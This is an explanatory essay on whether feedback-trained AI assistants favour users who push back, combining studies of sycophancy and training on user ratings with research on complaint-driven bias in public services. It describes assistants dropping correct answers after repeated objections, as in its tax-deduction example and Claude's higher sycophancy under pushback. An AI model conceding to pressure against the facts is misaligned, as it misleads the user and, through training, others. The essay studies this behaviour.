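# Do feedback-trained assistants favour the users who push back hardest?

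## What it would mean for an assistant to favour users who push back

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Their developers adjust them to give replies people find useful, based partly on how people rate replies, choose between them or complain about them. Assistants also tend to give way when a user disputes an answer. If complaints change the answer on the spot and also influence later versions of the model, people who complain readily may get better treatment than people who don't, and others may be worse off as a result.

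Suppose two office workers in the United States each ask an assistant whether they can deduct their daily commute from their income tax. The assistant correctly tells both that they can't. One accepts the answer. The other objects that friends do it every year, then that an accountant approved it, then that the assistant is plainly wrong. After the third objection, the assistant replies that the deduction is probably reasonable.

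The three objections are pushback, meaning messages that dispute, reject or demand a change to what the assistant has just said or done. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and counts even a doubting "are you sure?". The assistant's reversal is a concession, meaning that it adopts the answer or performs the action the user pushed for. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition, under which a model that hedges or half agrees has not conceded. The reversal on tax is also sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery when the facts or the user's own interests call for something else. If the assistant's first answer had been wrong, the same reversal would have been a concession but not sycophancy. Assertive users are those who often push back or give feedback, and quiet users are those who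 seldom do, whether or not they are right.

### How an assistant is trained

After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a model only continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. The model completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues with text about state governors, plant breeders' rights and the calendar.

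Developers turn such a model into an assistant in stages. They first train it on prompts paired with good answers until it reliably responds in that form. Next they collect preference data, records of which of two or more responses a person chose, and use them to train a separate reward model that estimates how much people would like a given response. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the assistant writes responses, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and small changes to the assistant make high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics or code, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check of the result, which people's displeasure doesn't affect. For other tasks, the reward signal is only a stand-in for quality, and Lambert warns that training can over-optimise it.

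In the standard recipe, annotators working to guidelines choose between responses, so ordinary users' complaints don't affect training. Several newer practices change this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The company withdrew the update within days as too sycophantic. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at their ratings before a launch. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict which responses would receive a heart, a reaction that users leave on about 0.1% of messages. The model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart to an assistant that has just turned them down.

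Users can also give feedback without rating anything. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, follow earlier work in sorting this implicit feedback into praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction: rewording the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to fix it, and asking for what was missing. They found the feedback noisy, and training on it improved results on short questions but not on longer, harder ones. The coding company Cursor nevertheless trains on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe turning these reactions into reward signals and releasing a new version of the company's model as often as every five hours. They judge each new version partly by how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up.

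### From one conversation to everyone's

The persistent commuter's objections affected the assistant's answers only within that conversation, and the model itself did not change. A language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, so the objections became part of that text and changed the next answer. A third commuter who asked the same question a minute later would still be correctly told no.

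Training can make the effect lasting and general. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take a logged reply and have the model assess it twice, once from the original conversation and once with the user's next message added as a hint about what is coming. For each piece of the reply they compute

log [ probability given the conversation and the user's next message ÷ probability given the conversation alone ].

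A negative value marks wording that the model would have been less likely to use had it known how the user would react, and training then makes such wording rarer. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a YES or NO answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. The method is meant to remove the extra words next time, without a complaint. After training on 14,000 real conversations, a model with 8 billion parameters improved on all five benchmarks in the main comparison. But the calculation does not depend on whether the complaint is fair. If a model would concede after seeing the commuter's objections, the same training would make it more likely to endorse the deduction from the start, for anyone who asks. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

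*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Meta, reaches a similar result through preference data. When a user objects to an answer, the model rewrites it, and the researchers add both versions to the training set, with the original labelled "dispreferred" and the rewrite "preferred". Two features limit the damage from bad objections. The researchers discard rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, and they train with a summary of each user's tastes attached, so that some of what the model learns applies only to users with similar tastes. By their count, 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, repeat a request with some feedback. They also note that some users give little feedback of any kind.

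### What counts as favour

The easiest kind of favour to measure is agreement, meaning how often the assistant ends up endorsing what the user said. But agreement is a poor guide to who is better off. The commuter who won the argument now holds a false belief and may have to pay a penalty, while the one who said nothing has the right answer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a less clear-cut case, in which an assistant agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. An assistant that gives assertive users more of this kind of agreement is treating them worse.

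Other concessions are valuable in themselves, such as a refund, a waived fee, a corrected error, or a second, more careful attempt at a task. If the two workers had asked a shop's assistant to take back a jacket after the deadline, one of them might have got a refund by objecting three times. That worker would be better off whether or not the objections had merit.

A user who pushes back can also gain influence over the future model, probably without noticing. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates users who all send feedback that reflects their own position, and each model adapts to the average from the people who chose it. Real users do not all send feedback, so an average can only cover those who do. If two groups of equal size push back in 40% and 10% of their conversations, the more vocal group writes four-fifths of the objections.

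How much that matters to quiet users depends on whether they want the same things as the users who push back. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model assess whether real complaints and corrections should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. In their example of one that should not, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then replies that it should be vegan, which is a reason to change only that user's recipe. When a complaint does generalise, quiet users benefit from improvements that other people asked for.

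### The gap in numbers

Suppose groups A and B push back with probabilities p_A and p_B, and that some outcome, say a refund, follows at rate r_1 after pushback and r_0 without it. Group A's overall rate is p_A·r_1 + (1 − p_A)·r_0. Group B's has the same form, and subtracting one from the other leaves

gap = (p_A − p_B)(r_1 − r_0).

In an invented example, group A pushes back 40% of the time and group B 10%, and the assistant gives refunds to 50% of users who push back and 20% of those who don't. Group A then gets refunds 32% of the time and group B 23%, a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap disappears if both groups push back equally often, or if pushing back doesn't affect the chance of a refund.

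An assistant might also react to signs of assertiveness before anyone has objected, such as an opening message making clear that the user won't accept a refusal. This adds a direct term to the formula. If such signs raised group A's refund rate by 5 points, with or without pushback, the gap would grow from 9 points to 14. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label their test messages for one such sign, user openness, which is how far a message signals willingness to hear disagreement. A similar effect in public offices is complaint-driven bias, in which officials serve a group better because they expect its members to complain if served badly.

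Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, against an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. According to the formula, the extra pushback would therefore raise the sycophancy rate for relationships by about half a percentage point (0.06 × 0.09). The sycophancy rate was actually 25% for relationships and 9% for guidance as a whole, so more frequent pushback can explain only a small part of the difference. Something else about relationship conversations must explain most of it, perhaps users' one-sided stories or more effective objections.

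Those groups are topics, not types of user. The difference between 18% and 9% also may not equal r_1 − r_0, which is meant to be the effect of pushing back. People may object more in conversations that were already likely to go badly. Anthropic's classifier also judged sycophancy partly by whether Claude held its position when challenged, a criterion that rarely applies in conversations without pushback.

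### When giving way is the right response

Yielding is not in itself a fault. Assistants make mistakes, and as Basta and colleagues point out, one that never concedes cannot be corrected. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much complaints help by asking models to revise flawed answers with and without them. On 1,000 real cases, seeing the user's feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. However, a judging model decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and human checkers often disagreed with it. The evidence is firmer for answers in which the researchers had planted the errors themselves. On those, artificial feedback raised the share fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

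Even an objection with no content can help. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, put multiple-choice questions to small open models and answered every reply with the same doubt, right or wrong: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B had 66% of its first answers right. Given room to reason, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and repaired 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When Lee cut its replies to 96 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, it repaired only 12.3% and the gain disappeared. Whether a challenge helps on balance follows a break-even rule. It does so when the share of first answers that are right is below

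correction rate ÷ (correction rate + cave rate),

where the cave rate is the share of right answers abandoned. For Qwen3-4B that comes to 76%. A model with the same habits and a better starting score would lose by being doubted.

A good assistant has to work out which objections deserve a concession, and it can learn little from the mere fact that a user objects, because people seem to object mainly when and because the assistant has disagreed with them. Huang selected WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. When users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Whether the assistant was right mattered less. After a challenge, 19% pushed back when a judging model rated the assistant correct and 24% when it did not, though a different judge's ratings gave a wider split, 14% against 27%.

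Quiet users keep the right answers that an assertive user might have talked the assistant out of, but they also keep the wrong ones. If a quiet user has a valid complaint and doesn't raise it, the assistant doesn't correct its answer. A gap between users can therefore be unfair even where every concession was deserved.

### Four links to test

The claim that assistants favour assertive users at other people's expense combines four separate claims. No study appears to have tested all four together.

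1. Some users push back more than others, and do so consistently enough to form groups. This is p_A − p_B.
2. Pushing back pays. This is r_1 − r_0, together with any direct response to signs of assertiveness, and the answer may differ between agreement and things of value.
3. Training carries the advantage into the model. It could do so by making the model readier to concede, which would widen the gap, or by building what assertive users ask for into the first answer that everyone receives, which could narrow it.
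4. Someone else loses. A corrected error need cost nobody anything. A refund costs the shop, and costs other customers too if the shop recovers the money through higher prices or a stricter policy, while a model that has learned from bad objections gives worse answers to people who never made them.

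## How the threat of complaint steers officials' effort

The assistant in the tax example changed its answer after an objection, but officials can act before one by taking more trouble over people they expect to object. Slough (2022), in *Squeaky Wheels and Inequality in Bureaucratic Service Provision*, models this behaviour mathematically and tests the model with phone calls to local government offices across Colombia. If Slough is right, people who are likely to complain can get better service even if they never complain.

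### A citizen, an official and a politician

The model has three actors. A citizen asks for a service, such as enrolment in a welfare programme, an official handles the request, and an elected politician oversees the official. They move in this order:

1. The official chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the citizen gets the service.
2. If the service doesn't arrive, the citizen decides whether to complain to the politician. Complaining has a cost, c_C, which covers such things as travel and learning the procedure.
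3. The politician chooses how intensively to audit the case, a, also between 0 and 1. With probability a, the citizen gets the service after all and the official pays a penalty of 1.

Each actor can foresee how the later ones will respond, so Slough solves the model backwards. The politician earns credit S for restoring a service, plus a bonus γ_P if the citizen belongs to a group the politician favours, and loses 1 by leaving a complaint unresolved. More intensive audits cost more, at a rate set by c_P. Weighing these up, the politician chooses

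a = (S + γ_P + q) / c_P,

where q is 1 if the citizen has complained and 0 otherwise. A complaint therefore raises the chance of getting the service back by 1/c_P. To a citizen who values the service at b, that is worth b/c_P, so the citizen complains if c_C is below b/c_P. People with higher costs stay silent however badly the office treats them.

The official gets satisfaction γ_B from serving a favoured group, wants to avoid the penalty, and finds additional effort increasingly burdensome, at a rate set by c_B. The best choice of effort is

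e = γ_B/c_B + (S + γ_P + I) / (c_B·c_P),

where I is 1 if this citizen would complain about a failure and 0 if not. The extra effort comes before anything has gone wrong.

Suppose neither the official nor the politician has favourites (γ_B = γ_P = 0), and let S = 1, c_B = 2 and c_P = 4. The last row of the table uses a formula from Slough's appendix, e + (1 − e)a, which adds the services that audits restore.

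| | Citizen who would complain | Citizen who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Official's effort (chance of service at first) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Chance that an audit restores a missing service | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chance of having the service in the end | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The likely complainer gains twice, once from the official's caution and again from the politician's response. Nobody in the example is prejudiced.

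Nobody in the model loses when the complainer gains. If complaining became impossible, the official's effort would fall to 0.125 for everyone, and the quiet citizen would be no better off. This is because the model assumes that effort on one case takes nothing from another. Slough argues that the assumption still gives the right average gap in an overloaded office, provided that the office serves people in order of arrival and that neither group tends to arrive first. But the model cannot show whether quiet citizens get less attention because others get more.

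Slough's remedy is to make complaining easier. If it became so easy that everyone would complain, officials' effort in the example would rise to 0.25 for everyone. Making it only slightly easier could widen the gap, because the people who become willing to complain might come mostly from the group that already complains more.

An extension of the model adds a burden to applying for the service. At some levels of that burden, only people who would complain about a failure find it worth applying. The office then treats all its applicants with the same care, and its records show no complaint-driven gap, because the citizens who wouldn't complain never applied.

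### Telling complaint-driven bias from prejudice

Real officials and politicians may well have favourites. Averaged over two groups, x and y, the gap in effort is

(difference in official's tastes) / c_B + (difference in politician's tastes + difference in share who would complain) / (c_B·c_P).

If 80% of group x and 30% of group y would complain, and tastes are neutral, the gap in the example is 0.5/8, or about 6 percentage points. This gap is complaint-driven bias, and its formula has the same form as the earlier one for gaps between users.

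An official's own prejudice or a politician's favouritism could produce the same 6-point gap, so Slough looks for conditions where the three explanations predict different results. Complaints and politicians' favouritism both affect officials through audits. If audits become costly enough, the bias from both disappears, while the official's own prejudice remains. So if the gap disappears where politicians can hardly intervene, that is evidence that officials' prejudice is not the only cause. To separate complaints from politicians' favouritism, Slough compares places where the two groups differ a lot in their ability to complain with places where they differ little. Bias caused by complaints should be larger where the groups differ a lot.

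### Phone calls to Colombian town halls

Slough hired twelve actresses to ring local government offices and ask about two national programmes. One, SISBÉN, is a register that assesses household poverty and gives access to at least 24 other programmes. The other, Más Familias en Acción, pays low-income families whose children attend school and health checks. The actresses made 1,836 calls to offices in 618 municipalities. Officials answered 1,194 calls, and the caller was able to ask her question in 911 of those. Officials realised that the call was staged in only six cases.

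Each actress played both lower-class and lower-middle-class callers. She changed her vocabulary and how she greeted the official and led up to the request, but not the wording of the question. Colombian listeners who didn't know which part she was playing chose the intended class in 77.5% of calls, chose the wrong one in 9% and were unsure about the rest. Slough also varied the callers' regional accents, whether they said they had recently moved to the municipality, and whether they asked an easy question about how to enrol or a more technical one.

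Lower-class callers got at least some usable information in 50% of answered calls. Lower-middle-class callers got it 8.1 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 14 points. Most of the difference was in partial answers. Complete and correct answers were rare, at about 10% for lower-class callers, and Slough detected no class gap in them. Officials told lower-class callers to come to the office without saying what to bring in 10.4% of their calls, and did this 3.9 points less often with lower-middle-class callers. A person who then arrives without the right documents has to make the trip again.

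No caller complained, so officials could only have been responding to what they expected. Slough attributes the gap to officials expecting complaints, though the experiment measured neither complaints nor what officials were thinking. Some background evidence supports this explanation. For instance, richer districts in Bogotá file more complaints per head. Slough also surveyed 73 officials in and around Bogotá and reports that 57 expected a mistaken decision to bring punishment. However, the survey question was about what would happen if a supervisor disagreed with their decision, and did not mention complaints from citizens.

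### Where the gap disappeared

The class gap was detectable on easy questions but not technical ones, and for SISBÉN but not Más Familias en Acción. Slough expected both patterns if oversight drives the bias. Politicians can check answers to simple questions more easily, and they have a history of interfering in SISBÉN, which is also the larger and less technical programme.

Neither comparison is strong. The class gap was 10.1 points larger on easy questions than on technical ones (p = 0.079). It was 6.7 points larger for SISBÉN than for the other programme, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24). Technical questions also take more work to answer, which in the model shrinks every kind of bias, including the official's own prejudice. Slough acknowledges this problem but points out that officials still answered many technical questions, so prejudice could have produced a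 gap there.

The gap was also clearest in the poorest third of municipalities and disappeared in the least poor third. Slough attributes this to local rank. In a town where most people are poor, a lower-middle-class caller ranks well above a lower-class one and is probably much better placed to complain, whereas in a richer town both rank near the bottom. Slough uses survey reports of joining protests as a proxy for ease of complaining, and people of higher local rank report joining more often.

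Political favouritism explains this pattern less well. A mayor seeking votes in a very poor town would want officials to look after the poor majority, yet lower-class callers did worst in those towns. The gap was also unrelated to electoral competition or the mayor's ideology. But the same pattern would appear if officials simply deferred to people of higher local rank, without considering complaints. The case against that explanation depends on the weaker comparisons by question and programme.

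In *Bureaucrats Driving Inequality in Access*, an earlier version of the paper, Slough (2018) considers whether officials were screening out people who didn't qualify. But screening should have favoured the lower-class callers, since both programmes exist mainly for people like them. Officials may have had a kinder reason for telling some callers just to come in, believing that these callers would follow the instructions better in person.

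The phone calls seem to affect who gets services. The class gap in receiving any information was 18.8 points in municipalities where SISBÉN enrolled fewer people than were living in poverty, and 2.9 points where enrolment looked about right. After Slough controlled for poverty, population and municipal finances, the gaps were 15.2 and 4.5 points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

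Slough registered the study before collecting the data, and the 2022 text still appears to be a working paper. Its evidence for a class gap is good, but its evidence that fear of complaints causes the gap is suggestive and comes mostly from where the gap appears. In a parallel from policing, *Going the Extra Mile* (2025) reports that police incidents in Black residential areas injured more civilians when they happened farther from the agency that oversees the police. Distance plausibly makes complaining harder, but it also makes other kinds of monitoring harder.

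### Fire alarms, police patrols and the temptation to say yes

Politicians rely on complaints to oversee officials, even though complaints can skew service towards people who are good at complaining. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named two approaches to oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, politicians examine a sample of an agency's decisions on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups ways to report problems, and step in when someone does. Patrols take up time on cases where nothing is wrong, while an alarm directs politicians to a particular case. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the United States Congress, which critics accused of neglecting oversight, was sensibly relying on alarms.

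Slough's politician uses both patrols and alarms. The terms S and γ_P represent the patrols, because they lead the politician to audit even when nobody has complained, and q represents the alarm. Patrols also protect quiet citizens, so the official in the example makes some effort for them.

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), the economist Canice Prendergast describes when complaints work well. In his model, an official gathers evidence and makes a decision, and the client knows what the right decision was. If clients complain whenever the official is wrong, and only then, the overseer can investigate every complaint and nothing else. The official then has good reason to work carefully and decide honestly. This argument requires clients to want the same outcome as the overseer. In *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002), Prendergast concludes that when they want different things,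 feedback can make people worse off overall, and limiting the right to complain may be efficient.

Many clients do want something different. A guilty suspect wants to go free as much as an innocent one does, and a lazy student wants an A as much as a diligent one. People like these will complain about a wrongful refusal but keep quiet about a wrongful favour. An official can then avoid trouble by saying yes. According to Prendergast, an official will honestly refuse a request only if

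(1 − accuracy) × (chance of investigating a complaint) ≤ accuracy × (chance of investigating an unchallenged approval).

Accuracy is the probability that the official's judgement is right. The left side is the risk that an investigation exposes an honest refusal as mistaken. The right side is the risk of getting caught after approving a request that the official believed should fail. If the overseer investigates every complaint and officials are right 90% of the time, the overseer must also check at least 11% of unchallenged approvals. If officials are right 60% of the time, that minimum rises to 67%.

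Checking so many approvals is expensive, and most of them turn out to be correct. Prendergast shows that the best compromise is for the overseer to deliberately ignore some valid complaints and check more approvals than would otherwise be worthwhile. In a version of the model where the cost of checking grows with the square of its probability and officials are right 60% of the time, the overseer should investigate about 79% of complaints and 53% of unchallenged approvals. If officials were not tempted to give in, the best figures would be 100% and 40%. Making officials wait until they are surer of a decision also helps, but it causes the delays for which bureaucracies are notorious.

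Evidence from Los Angeles suggests that police make fewer arrests when complaints against them are taken more seriously. After a scandal, the city's police department began treating public complaints about officers much more seriously in 1998, then relaxed its scrutiny in late 2002. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, found that arrests relative to reported crimes fell by 40% in the first period and recovered in the second. The fall was almost 50% for drug offences and prostitution, where there is often no victim to object if officers don't make an arrest. The separate Los Angeles Sheriff Department showed no such change, even at stations surrounded by areas that the city's officers patrolled, so regional trends are an unlikely explanation.

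Some of the lost arrests may have been unjustified. But ProMarket, an economics publication, reports that homicides rose as the police withdrew, a harm to people outside the dispute between officers and suspects. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago concludes that victims also need a part in oversight. Prendergast deliberately leaves victims out of the model. It suits cases where the people harmed by a wrongful favour don't know about it or aren't organised enough to object.

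### From officials to assistants

An AI assistant is in roughly the official's position, with its developer as the politician and its users as the citizens. Ratings and recorded objections correspond to complaints, and the reward signal corresponds to the penalty. Developers cannot read every conversation, so they use ratings as a fire alarm. Paying annotators to judge replies against guidelines is closer to a police patrol.

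Prendergast's model fits assistants better than Slough's. In Slough's model, citizens complain only when they haven't received a service they asked for, and more effort from the official always helps them. The commuter in the tax example complained about a correct answer. Once the assistant had wrongly agreed, the commuter had no reason to leave a thumbs-down, just as the guilty suspect has no reason to complain about not being arrested. Ratings are therefore likely to reveal wrongful refusals more often than wrongful agreement. By Prendergast's logic, a developer should check a sample of conversations that left users satisfied, and should not act on every complaint.

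One important difference is that complaints against officials are investigated. Slough's official suffers only if an audit reverses the decision, and Prendergast assumes that investigators always discover the truth, so nobody gains by disputing a correct decision. A thumbs-down that goes straight into the reward signal lowers a reply's score whether or not the reply deserved it. Jin and colleagues check rewritten answers with a reward model, which partly substitutes for an audit, but a reward model that has learned to prefer agreeable answers would let many bad rewrites through.

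Pushback in a conversation also goes to the assistant, whereas the citizens Slough describes complain to the official's superiors. The assistant can concede in its next message, which benefits the user even if the developer never sees the exchange.

The largest difference is that an assistant need not anticipate anything. Slough's official anticipates a complaint, an audit and a penalty, and would relax on learning that the politician had stopped reading complaints. A language model keeps whatever habits past ratings have trained into it. If curt opening messages often preceded bad ratings, training could make the model more accommodating towards curt users without the model expecting them to complain. The habit would persist after the developer stopped collecting ratings, until further training changed it.

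This can favour assertive users in particular only if something in the conversation distinguishes them. Officials in Colombia could tell a caller's class from her first words. If an assertive user and a quiet one open with the same message, and the assistant knows nothing else about them, it has no basis for treating them differently, so whatever it has learned from past complaints affects both alike. Experiments that train models on ratings can test whether they learn to pick up subtler signs.

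## Who complains to public services and what complaining gets them

Slough's phone calls to Colombian offices included no complaints, whereas most research in this area studies complaints that people made. Much of it uses records from 311, the phone number, website or app through which residents of many North American cities report potholes, graffiti and other non-emergency problems. Such research has to separate who reports a problem from how the city treats the report. A city could treat every report identically and still serve some neighbourhoods badly, because people there report a smaller share of their problems.

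### Boston's sidewalks

If a street generates no repair requests, its sidewalks may be in good condition, or its residents may not bother to report the damage. In Boston, researchers can tell which is true because the city measured the condition of its sidewalks in 2012 and 2015. *Where the Sidewalk Ends* (de Benedictis-Kessner, 2023) matched 24,527 stretches of sidewalk across the two surveys, each scored from 0 to 100, and counted the repair requests that residents made between them.

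Sidewalks improved by an average of 1.6 points in neighbourhoods with an above-median share of white residents and deteriorated by 0.9 points in the rest. The gap between richer and poorer neighbourhoods was smaller and disappeared after adjustment for the sidewalks' condition in 2012, but the association with race remained.

Whiter neighbourhoods also made more requests, but differences in reporting explain only part of the unequal repair. Sidewalks in whiter neighbourhoods tended to improve even on streets where nobody had made a request, while those in other neighbourhoods improved as much only on streets with at least three requests.

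City workers may explain some of the rest, because they sometimes log and fix other problems they notice while out on a repair. They logged an average of 19 such sidewalk jobs in whiter neighbourhoods and 16 elsewhere. Some residents may also have complained directly to politicians, but Boston does not release records of those emails and calls, so the 311 figures may understate how much complaints matter.

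These data are observational, and residents don't make requests at random. A request often means a sidewalk has recently broken, which would make requests look less effective than they are. That may be why, in the main regression, streets with more requests improved slightly less in the whitest neighbourhoods. Race and requests together explained less than 1% of the variation between streets.

### Whether cities treat requests alike

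An experiment in Calgary, Canada, avoided this difficulty by choosing at random which problems to report. In February 2025, university students looked for pairs of similar problems in the same neighbourhood, such as two patches of graffiti. They flipped a coin to decide which one to report, then returned three to ten days later to check on both. Ahmad, Eng and colleagues (2025) report in *Do 311 Service Request Systems Increase Responsiveness?* that 37% of the 250 problems were gone. Reporting a problem raised the chance that it was gone by about 26 percentage points, which implies that roughly half of the reported problems and a quarter of the unreported ones were gone. In the earlier notation, the 26-point increase is an estimate of r_1 − r_0, the effect of speaking up.

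The researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on how disadvantaged a neighbourhood was. They describe this null result as precise, but its 95% confidence interval is wide. Across the roughly 40-point range of disadvantage scores in their graph, a report could be worth anything from about 40 percentage points less to 35 points more in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods than in the least.

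Better evidence of equal treatment comes from Hamel and Holliday's *Unequal Responsiveness in City Service Delivery* (2024), which covers about 42 million requests in 13 large American cities. It found no evidence that cities handled the same type of request faster for whiter and richer neighbourhoods. Those neighbourhoods did get faster responses on average, apparently because poorer and less white neighbourhoods tended to ask for things that take longer. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, described in Governing's *Is 311 Fair?*, found that Los Angeles removed graffiti faster in wealthy areas but dealt with dead animals faster in poorer ones.

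Raw averages can therefore mislead. The Philadelphia Citizen reports that residents of the median lower-income postal district in Philadelphia wait about 54% longer than those of the median higher-income one. The city might be neglecting poorer districts, or residents there might be requesting more difficult work.

Some evidence points to unequal treatment. MSI's *Does IT Lead to More Equal Treatment?* summarises a study of Boston in which complaints from more highly educated areas were likely to be resolved faster. Complaining through a smartphone app, which standardises how people describe a problem, removed at least part of that advantage. An articulate complaint may therefore do better than a clumsy one about the same problem. People usually complain to an AI assistant in their own words, without a form to even out differences in wording.

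### How equal treatment produces unequal service

The earlier formula for gaps between users also applies to neighbourhoods. Suppose residents report 60% of problems in one neighbourhood and 20% in another, and a report raises the chance of a fix within days by 26 percentage points in both, as in Calgary. The first neighbourhood would then have about 10 percentage points more of its problems fixed within days (0.4 × 0.26). Statistics on response times wouldn't show this gap, because they measure time from the first report and leave out problems that nobody reports.

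Neighbourhoods with the worst conditions don't necessarily report the most problems. *Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2020) compared 311 reports in Kansas City, Missouri, with inspectors' scores for 29,884 stretches of street and a survey with about 21,000 responses. Low-income and minority neighbourhoods had worse streets and less satisfied residents, yet were less likely to report street conditions. Their residents gave priority to more serious problems, so a neighbourhood that reports few potholes may have more urgent things to complain about.

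### Estimating reporting from duplicates

Inspecting every street is expensive, and many kinds of problem have no independent count. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use a city's own records to estimate how readily people report problems. Their method depends on several people reporting the same problem. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and later ones indicate how often people who come across it report it.

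For each problem, the researchers count the reports that arrive after the first one, stopping when the city inspects or works on it, or after a fixed period such as 100 days. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group of similar problems is

reporting rate = total further reports ÷ total days of observation.

If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average delay before the first report is 1 divided by that rate. Suppose two districts each have 100 fallen branches that stay in place for 10 days after the first report. If the branches in one district attract 200 duplicate reports in that time, the rate is 0.2 reports per branch per day and the average delay is 5 days. If those in the other attract 50, the rate is 0.05 and the average delay is 20 days. The number of branches that fell doesn't affect either estimate, so the method separates reporting from need. Liu and colleagues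 prove that without duplicate reports, it is impossible to tell from the records whether a district has few problems or its residents seldom report them.

They applied a fuller version, which adjusts for the type of problem and the risk it poses, to three years of requests about street trees in New York. The estimated delay for a typical hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or sidewalks, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Areas with more graduates, higher incomes and more white residents had higher reporting rates, though each association was modest. For example, a rise of one standard deviation in the white share of the population went with a 5.8% higher rate. Crowded areas have more people to notice a damaged tree, but adjusting for population density barely changed these associations.

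Late reporting explained only part of the difference in service. For the most dangerous problems, the median time from occurrence to resolution, including the city's own delays, was within 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly but the city took a long time to resolve them, so more reporting would do little to help there.

New York's parks department was considering several remedies, including more inspections in areas that report little. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, that would add "police patrols" (inspections) to a system that relies on "fire alarms" (complaints).

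### What people ask for

Some complaints are much easier to resolve than others. Kumar (2025), in *How the content of digital complaints shapes bureaucratic responsiveness in Mumbai*, studied about 20,000 complaints about the city's water service from 2016 to 2018. Officials addressed 44% of them, and a smaller share of those from marginalised citizens. The difference disappeared once Kumar accounted for what each complaint was about. Marginalised groups had worse service, so their complaints were harder to resolve.

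India Housing Report's *How the content of demands shapes government responsiveness* (2022), an account of a talk on an earlier version of the research, says officials responded more often to complaints about leaks than to complaints about shortages. Areas with worse service were more likely to complain about shortages. Shortages are harder to fix because, unlike repairing a leak, relieving one can mean diverting water from other households, who may then complain themselves. Kumar argues that officials avoid such requests partly for this reason.

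This differs from Slough's model, in which one citizen's gain takes nothing from other citizens. In Mumbai, people who already have water keep their share partly because they might complain if they lost it. Even if officials have no prejudice against poorer complainants, their priorities can preserve the inequality that caused the complaints.

### Repairs that prompt more requests

Trucco (2017), in *Broken Cities*, tested whether a government response changes how readily people complain. Working with the city of Buenos Aires, Trucco took 1,096 unresolved complaints about broken sidewalks and randomly chose 509 for early repair. Each complaint came from a different person and a different block. The city completed 91% of the early repairs, while the other 587 blocks waited as a comparison group.

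Complaints about other problems rose by about 20% on the chosen blocks and those next to them, mostly in the first month. Most of the new complaints came from people with no earlier complaints in records going back to January 2013. The original complainants wrote again only about faults in the repair.

Repairs by utility companies did not lead to more complaints, so crews working on the street were probably not just reminding neighbours of other things that needed fixing. Faster responses to complaints did prompt more new ones. Both results suggest that people had learned that complaining works.

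In Trucco's model, as in Slough's, people complain when they expect the benefit to be worth the trouble, so a more responsive government receives more complaints. The government would also lose more support by ignoring an area where many people have complained, so more complaints make a response more likely. If both effects are strong enough, an area can settle into a stable state of either many complaints and good service or few complaints and poor service. Two neighbourhoods with the same problems and similar residents could end up in different states because of their past experience with the city.

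The experiment supports the first half of this loop well but offers weaker evidence for the second. In the following six months, tree maintenance was more likely on blocks chosen for repair, but only on those with many earlier complaints about trees. The rise in complaints also faded quickly, so the repairs don't seem to have moved neighbourhoods permanently into the better state.

Other cities show signs of the same loop. When Mumbai cut its water supply, complaints about shortages rose only in areas where officials had been responsive before. The Rappaport Institute's *311 Usage and Civic Engagement in Boston* (2026) describes "virtuous" and "vicious" cycles, in which good or bad service shapes residents' view of the city.

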